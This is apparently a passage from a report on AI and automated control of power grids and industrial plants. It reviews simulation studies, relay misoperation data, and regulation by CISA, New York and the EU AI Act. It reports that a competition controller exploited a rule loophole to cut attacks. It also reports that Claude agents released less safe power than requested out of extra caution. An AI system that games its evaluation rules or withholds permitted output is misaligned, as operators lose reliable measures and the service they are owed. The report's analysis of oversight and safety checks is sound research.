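When a system acts as well as detects, its mistakes change the conditions it must handle next. The competition Learning to Run a Power Network has tested controllers on simulated grids since 2019. In the 2026 edition, a controller had to keep a grid with 186 lines and 62 generators running for a simulated week, in five-minute steps, while an opponent disconnected lines without warning. A line tripped if it stayed overloaded for more than three steps, so a bad action could start a cascade.

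Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe a controller that works as follows:

1. It generates possible actions, such as switching a line, changing a generator's output or charging a battery.
2. It simulates the next ten minutes for each action.
3. It chooses the action with the best predicted result, or does nothing if no action helps.

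The controller completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test. The team also ran another 764 weeks to compare the controller with simpler methods and to measure the effect of removing parts of it.

| Controller | Weeks completed, of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Full controller without one of its optimisers | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| That optimiser alone | 70 |

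Used alone, the optimiser did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it called for changes that generators could not make. In the full controller, which simulated the optimiser's proposals before using them, the same program helped to complete 75 more weeks. The full controller has many other parts, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the simulated check, but it does show that a program that proposes harmful actions can be useful inside a system that tests them first.

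Part of the result comes from a loophole in the competition's rules. The opponent can't attack a region while one of the lines on its target list there is already disconnected, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region. This reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and accounted for 27 of the completed weeks. On a real grid, keeping lines disconnected would leave less spare capacity and might not deter attackers.

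The controller's final version did not use machine learning to choose actions. The team had tried learned models that suggested, ranked or directly chose actions, and found no measurable benefit. The models that chose actions directly made worse choices as they were trained. This is evidence against those models but not against learned control in general, since a learned controller won an earlier edition of the competition.

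Other tests suggest that a learned controller needs a separate check. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for such controllers, those trained without safety limits overloaded lines, while those trained with limits performed poorly and still violated the limits. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, left the limits out of training and checked each action in simulation before carrying it out. On a small grid, this raised the average survival time from 164 to 188 steps out of 200. Random actions with a check lasted only 102 steps, so the check could not make up for a poor controller. The main comparison had only 30 runs, and Malik reports no margins of error.

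### Language models running a simulated plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, asked language models to recover two simulated plants from faults. One plant mixes liquids in four tanks. The other is a chemical reactor that needs constant cooling. Conventional software identified the fault, and the rest of the process had five steps:

1. A planning agent chooses the operating state that the plant should move to.
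2. An action agent chooses the pumps, valves or control targets needed to get there.
3. A simulation tests these actions.
4. Fixed rules check the simulated result against the plant's safety limits.
5. If the result fails, the agents receive an explanation and try again. After a set number of attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. In the totals below, a run counts as a failure if the agents did not find an acceptable solution, even if the safety system then kept the plant safe.

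| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant, weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing plant, faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing plant, three other faults | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reactor, two other faults | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Both models were already old when the study appeared, and current models are much more capable, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the failure rates.

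With the faulty sensor, GPT-4o-mini's planning agent often sent the liquid through an unnecessary bypass. The action agent then carried out the wrong plan, choosing the correct pumps and valves for it every time. With the weakened pump, the plan was right, but the action agent reconsidered the fault and also switched on the main pump. Of the 184 commands it gave to switch something on, 71 were wrong.

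The check kept these errors from reaching the plant, but explaining them to the agents did not always help. GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two corrections to deal with the stuck cooling valve, but it always succeeded. GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a rejected answer to the same problem. The study did not test the agents without the check or against a conventional recovery program, so it can't show how much either the check or the language models improved on existing methods.

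It also did not test the effect of a wrong diagnosis; the agents always received the correct fault. This omission matters because the simulation in step 3 starts from the same diagnosis as the plan. If the software diagnosed a pump fault when a valve had failed, the agents would plan for a faulty pump, and the simulation, which would also assume a faulty pump, could approve a harmful action.

Recovery took about half a minute for the mixing plant and 50 seconds for the reactor. That is fast enough for tanks that fill slowly, but too slow for a relay, which has to act within a tenth of a second.

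### When the agent and the check share the same records

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) used a simulated local grid with 26 solar plants to test what happens when an agent and the check on its actions rely on the same incorrect information. Each request was to let some of the plants produce more power, and about half of the requests would have pushed the voltage above its limit.

The most troublesome error was in the records of how solar plants connect to the grid. Local lines often have three live wires, called phases, and the records listed one plant on the wrong phase. A computer model built from those records predicted the voltage rise on the wrong wire. An agent using the model would classify the request as safe, and a check using the same model would give the same result. The two gas regulators on Winthrop Avenue had a similar problem, because both measured the pressure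 in the same disused pipe.

Xia compared several checks. The independent ones used readings from voltage meters near the solar plants. They could also allow a quarter or half of the requested increase first and compare the actual voltage change with the predicted one.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved, with the wrong phase on record | Safe requests refused, with correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Model built from the records | 42% | 3% |
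| Same model, with the voltage limit lowered by 0.5% | 13% | 51% |
| Same model, plus independent meters | 28% | 21% |
| Same model, plus independent meters and a trial increase | 12% | 22% |

Lowering the limit was about as safe as the last method but refused more than twice as many safe requests. All the safe requests were within 1% of the voltage limit, so each check would refuse fewer safe requests in ordinary operation. Even the best check approved about one in eight unsafe requests, partly because the meters' records contained the same wrong phase.

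Xia then gave the decisions to three of Anthropic's Claude models. When the recorded phase was wrong, a simple program that trusted the model of the grid caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe cases. Without any enforced check, Haiku 5.5 caused four violations, Sonnet 5.5 one and Opus 5.5 none. The agents usually read the independent meters without being told to, and often approved only part of a request. With the independent check added, there was one violation across all 69 decisions.

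Because of this caution, the agents released only 68% to 76% of the requested power even when the records were correct and the requests were safe. The simple program with the independent check released 96%, so it was more useful here than the careful agents.

In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could use the independent check as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases when it was optional, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. When the recorded phase was wrong, 18% to 26% of unsafe requests still ended in a violation, nearly always after the check had approved the action. These agents needed a more accurate check, though making the check compulsory is still worthwhile for agents that might skip it.

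### From simulation to live operation

Simulations let researchers repeat the same emergency hundreds of times and change one part of the system at a time, which nobody could do on a working grid. They can show that one controller is better than another under the same conditions and expose bad actions without risk.

These test results are much less reliable as predictions of how often a system will fail in service. In the grid competition, the controller planned with nearly the same equations that governed the grid it was controlling. Vyas and colleagues also assume that their simulation represents the plant accurately, and say that it can't test faults that nobody has modelled. Xia's study is more realistic in this respect because it kept the true grid separate from the operator's records, but it simulated only one local grid and a few kinds of error.

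The real incidents suggest that these gaps matter. A simulation that used the official rules for Spanish generators would have kept some plants connected at voltages where they actually tripped. In Virginia, grid planners did not know when the data centres would switch to backup power. An AI agent tested on the same information would have learned from a simulated grid that behaved differently from the real one.

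There is still little evidence that learned systems prevent cascades. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Systems*, Guo and Xing (2026) trained several models to predict how a cascade would develop after two lines failed in a simulated grid. One model predicted which lines would end up out of service with an error rate of up to 14%. Such a prediction could help an operator decide which load to disconnect, but the study did not test whether anyone could use it to stop a cascade. Entergy's results come closer to showing a real benefit, though they concern local outages.

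No public investigation is known to have traced a blackout or an industrial accident to a learned detector or an AI agent. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few can act on their own and nobody publishes how many hours they have run. Errors by advisory systems would also be hard to find. If an operator followed a model's bad advice, investigators might record the result as human error unless the company had logged it.

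## Rules for automated and AI control of infrastructure

North American power companies must investigate and report errors by their protection relays, so the relays' error rate is public. No comparable figures exist for learned detectors and AI agents. Newer rules address AI directly, but they would produce different evidence.

| Approach | What it asks for | Whom it binds | Evidence it produces |
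|---|---|---|---|
| Misoperation reporting, North America | Investigation, correction and reporting of relay errors | Owners of protection on the main grid | Yearly counts of errors and their causes |
| Guidance from nine security agencies, December 2025 | Human oversight, fallbacks and testing | Nobody | None, unless operators publish their results |
| New York order, September 2026 | A report on AI use twice a year | The state's gas, water and electric utilities | A list of AI uses and types of model |
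| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Risk management, testing, logs and human oversight | Makers and users of AI safety components | Technical files, logs and reports of serious incidents |

### What counts as a relay misoperation

A misoperation occurs when protection fails to operate, operates too slowly, or operates when it should not, according to the *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that work with NERC. Failures and slow responses are misses, and unneeded operations are false trips.

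NERC's binding standard on misoperations, PRC-004, sets out what an owner must do after one of its breakers opens:

1. Within 120 days, determine whether its protection misoperated.
2. If the cause is unknown, keep investigating at least once every two calendar quarters until it finds the cause or formally declares that it cannot.
3. Within 60 days of finding the cause, write a plan to correct it, or explain why no correction would help.
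4. Check whether the same problem affects its other protection systems, including those at other sites.
5. Carry out the plan.

Checking other sites matters most for preventing cascades, because a wrong setting on one relay is often on many others too. The aim is to find common-cause failures while they are still doing little harm.

Owners also send NERC their counts, which give a yearly rate:

misoperation rate = misoperations ÷ all operations of protection systems.

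### Has the rate fallen?

The counts below come from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), and the rates follow from them.

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The fall in misoperations in 2024 is too large to be due to chance. At the average rate of the previous four years, that year's operations would have included about 1,250 misoperations, give or take about 35 from random variation.

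However, most of the 2024 fall in the misoperation rate came from the larger number of operations. Misoperations fell by 3%, while operations rose by 8%. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the rate would have been 6.1%. Bad weather causes more faults and so more operations, and 2024 brought several damaging hurricanes. Dividing by operations is fair for relays that misoperate during a fault, since more faults give them more chances to misoperate. But some relays trip when there is no fault, and a stormy year makes those errors look rarer even if the relays haven't improved.

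The regions also differ a great deal:

| Region | Rate in 2020 | Rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest (MRO) | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Texas | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| West (WECC) | 4.7% | 4.5% |

NERC attributes part of the rise in the Northeast's misoperation rate to flooding, more errors at power stations, and a change in how one company decides what to report. Some equipment also misoperated repeatedly before its owner finished correcting it. About half of the region's misoperations have historically happened without a fault, so a drop in total operations also raised the rate.

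Longer records from two regions also show a decline. The misoperation rate in ReliabilityFirst's area was above 11% from 2016 to 2019, according to its *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) describes a decline in the West over about a decade. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projects a 2025 rate in the Midwest close to the 2024 figure. The West's rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025.

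### How much credit the rule deserves

The rule probably helped, but these figures cannot show by how much. The duty to investigate and correct applied in every region throughout the five years, so there is no region without the rule to compare against. The Northeast got worse even with the rule in place. NERC also credits workshops and task forces, and Bernhagen credits better data and outreach to companies.

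Incorrect settings and relay failures remained the most common causes of misoperations, and the mix of causes hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. If companies were learning mainly from each other's wrong settings, the share caused by incorrect settings should have shrunk. The repeat errors in the Northeast are more direct evidence for the rule, since they suggest that equipment tends to go wrong again until its owner corrects the cause. NERC (2026) plans to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, with detailed accounts of events for protection engineers. The analysis could help show which corrections work.

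Misoperations were about 6% of operations in 2024 but played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that NERC analysed. The contrast is partly due to NERC's criteria, which select disturbances that disconnected more equipment than the design intended. Still, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory study *NERC MISOPS* notes that misoperations have worsened most cascading blackouts.

Most relay misoperations are false trips. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* records 53 misoperations in the West, of which only six were failures to trip or slow trips. A relay can trip falsely at any time but can miss a fault only when one occurs, so these counts don't show that relays rarely miss the faults that occur.

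The rule has a large gap because it defines correct operation by what the equipment's owner intended. The Sammis-Star relay in 2003 worked as its designers intended, so its owner could have argued that it had not misoperated. The same is true of the line relays in Virginia, which isolated the faulty line correctly both times. The rule does not cover the data centres' backup equipment, although NERC has proposed a new category, "Computational Load Entity", that would make its standards binding on large computing sites (American Public Power Association, 2026). The rule also excludes most of PG&E's fast-trip lines, because they belong to local distribution networks.

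Such a rule would have been more useful in Spain. Operators whose plants tripped below the required voltage on ordinary days would have had to find out why and then check their other sites. ENTSO-E's panel has recommended similar investigations.

### The agencies' advice on AI in industrial plants

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply it to simpler automation. The guidance is voluntary.

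Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. Models have improved quickly, and in Xia's simulated grid Claude Opus 5.5 caused no violations in 23 unsafe cases where the recorded phase was wrong. But no failures in 23 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 13% (3 ÷ 23). Under IEC 61508, the main industrial standard for safety systems, even the lowest of four levels allows an automatic shutdown to fail in fewer than one in ten of the cases where it is needed. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30 trials without a failure. The next two levels take about 300 and 3,000, and the trials have to resemble real emergencies. The advice therefore remains sensible for a model that would be the last defence against an accident.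 It still allows a design like the one Vyas and colleagues tested, in which language models proposed actions and fixed rules decided whether they were safe.

The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI system's results must be to trigger that switch. Such a limit is easier to apply to false alarms than to misses. A plant can count false alarms within weeks, but if it has one real fault a year, a detector that misses one fault in five still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of catching every fault for five years. Replaying recordings of past faults, or creating harmless test faults, would reveal the detector's weakness much sooner.

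Returning to manual control also requires people who can still run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that staff may lose this skill, and recommend training them to check an AI system's output against other instruments or their own senses. They also advise buyers to insist on being able to turn off AI features that vendors build into their equipment.

The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the base rate of real faults. Their example of how to plan an AI project is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. They give it numerical targets, such as 25% less downtime, but say only that false alarms should be "rare". A number would be more useful. If a company checks 100 generators every month and five fail in a year, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 12 false alarms a year against at most five correct ones. That would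 be acceptable if the company inspected the generator after each alarm, but expensive if it replaced the generator each time. However, the base rate is only a starting point, and Enbridge's staff at Marshall relied on it too heavily.

### Can a person approve an action that takes milliseconds?

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI systems' active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". But a person cannot approve an action that must happen in milliseconds, so a rule requiring approval for every trip would let a faulted line burn until the operator responded.

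The objection is weak against the guidance as written, because conventional relays can continue to act alone and the agencies warn that AI systems may be too slow for some control tasks. The objection becomes serious when someone wants a learned model to act as fast as a relay.

The usual reply is that people should exercise their judgement earlier. They can decide how the system works, choose its settings, limit what it may do, and control when a new version goes into service. Earlier cases show what each decision can achieve or get wrong:

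| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor |
| Settings | A manufacturer set solar inverters to trip after 10 milliseconds of low frequency |
| Limits | The revised MCAS stops while pilots can still control the aircraft with the column |
| Release | CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers without stages |

Rules that can be checked in advance work well for relays. After the 2003 blackout, NERC wrote PRC-023, a standard on how much load a relay must tolerate. Its basic criterion is that a relay must not trip when the line carries up to 150% of its four-hour rating, even if the voltage has sagged to 85% of normal. An engineer can calculate beforehand whether a setting complies, and the relay then applies the engineer's decision in milliseconds. This standard addresses the Sammis-Star problem much more directly than misoperation reporting does.

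Approving a learned model means trusting its tests, because an engineer usually can't work out from its parameters when it will trip. But a detector that does well in tests can fail when the plant changes, as Shi and colleagues found. Most of the protection therefore has to come from limits outside the model. For example, a grid operator could let a learned controller disconnect at most 300 megawatts of customers in ten minutes and require a person's approval for more. This would limit the harm from a false alarm, but it would also have blocked most of the 1,500-megawatt cut that could have contained the Ohio blackout. Someone has to choose between these risks in advance, and a conventional load-shedding scheme may still have to handle the largest emergencies.

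Decisions made in advance can be wrong too. Airbus's engineers had plenty of time to consider the 1.2-second hold that led to the dive of Qantas flight 72. Human approval during an event can also fail. Enbridge's staff decided badly despite having hours to think, and Waymo's remote employees could not keep up when many cars sent requests for help at once. Approval is worth waiting for only if the person has enough time, has information that the machine lacks, and can handle the number of requests on the worst day.

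CISA and its partners suggest a workable compromise for AI that changes a plant's control logic, with safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes in the plant's state as points where a person can step in. They also hold that people remain responsible for functional safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm. This makes sense even when nobody could have stopped a particular action, because someone chose the conditions under which the AI could take it.

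### New York's reports on AI use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) calls the move one of the first of its kind in the United States. The requirement covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

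Utilities already use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said some of this work had benefited New Yorkers but new tools also bring risks. The concerns include privacy and models that make up information. Dennis DiBari, of the state's Department of Public Service, described AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that did not exist a few years ago.

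Each utility must explain how it uses AI and whether the models are generative or conventional machine learning. The first reports were due within 60 days, by about 16 November. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide the requested inventory.

An inventory is a sensible first step, because regulators can't supervise systems they don't know about. But whether a model advises a person or acts by itself matters more than its type, and a list of uses doesn't show how often the systems are wrong. The commission could borrow NERC's approach and ask utilities for the number of automatic actions, false trips and misses, and what they did about each error. Two reports a year would then begin to show whether the systems were improving.

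The order would have revealed little about the earlier grid failures, because the equipment involved followed fixed rules. It is useful for finding machine-learning systems that might otherwise be discovered only after an accident.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property.

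The company that supplies such a system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life;
- use suitable data and test the system's accuracy and robustness;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- monitor it in service and report serious incidents.

The infrastructure company that uses the system must follow its instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep the logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

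The Act is mostly consistent with the argument for early judgement, since it does not require a person to approve each action of an infrastructure system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stop it in a safe state. If a detector acts in milliseconds, nobody can stop it before its first mistake, but stopping it can prevent later ones. This helps only if other protection then takes over.

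Suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance and register the systems with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database, so most of the evidence will be available to regulators but not to outside researchers. Suppliers must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days. Spain restored power in 16 hours, so a similar blackout might not count as irreversible, but it could still be reportable if it seriously harmed people or property.

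The exclusions matter even more:

- The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only executes rules written by people. This excludes the relays, regulators, flight computers and flight-plan software in the earlier incidents.
- Aircraft and road vehicles come under separate EU laws, so most of the Act's duties would not apply to a driverless taxi.
- Components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of infrastructure, so a product like CrowdStrike's would probably fall outside this category even where it uses machine learning.
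- The list of supplies does not mention oil, so a learned leak detector on a pipeline like Enbridge's may not qualify.

There is also some doubt about whether AI that runs a grid counts as a safety component under the Act. The preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A learned relay fits that description well, but a controller that balances power flows may not, because the grid needs it to function, even though its errors could black out a region. The definition in the body of the law is broader and carries more legal weight, but suppliers have a reason to prefer the narrow reading.

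These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to move the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Systems on the market before then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Grid and plant equipment often stays in service for decades, so a learned protection system sold in November 2027 could still be running under the exemption in the 2040s.
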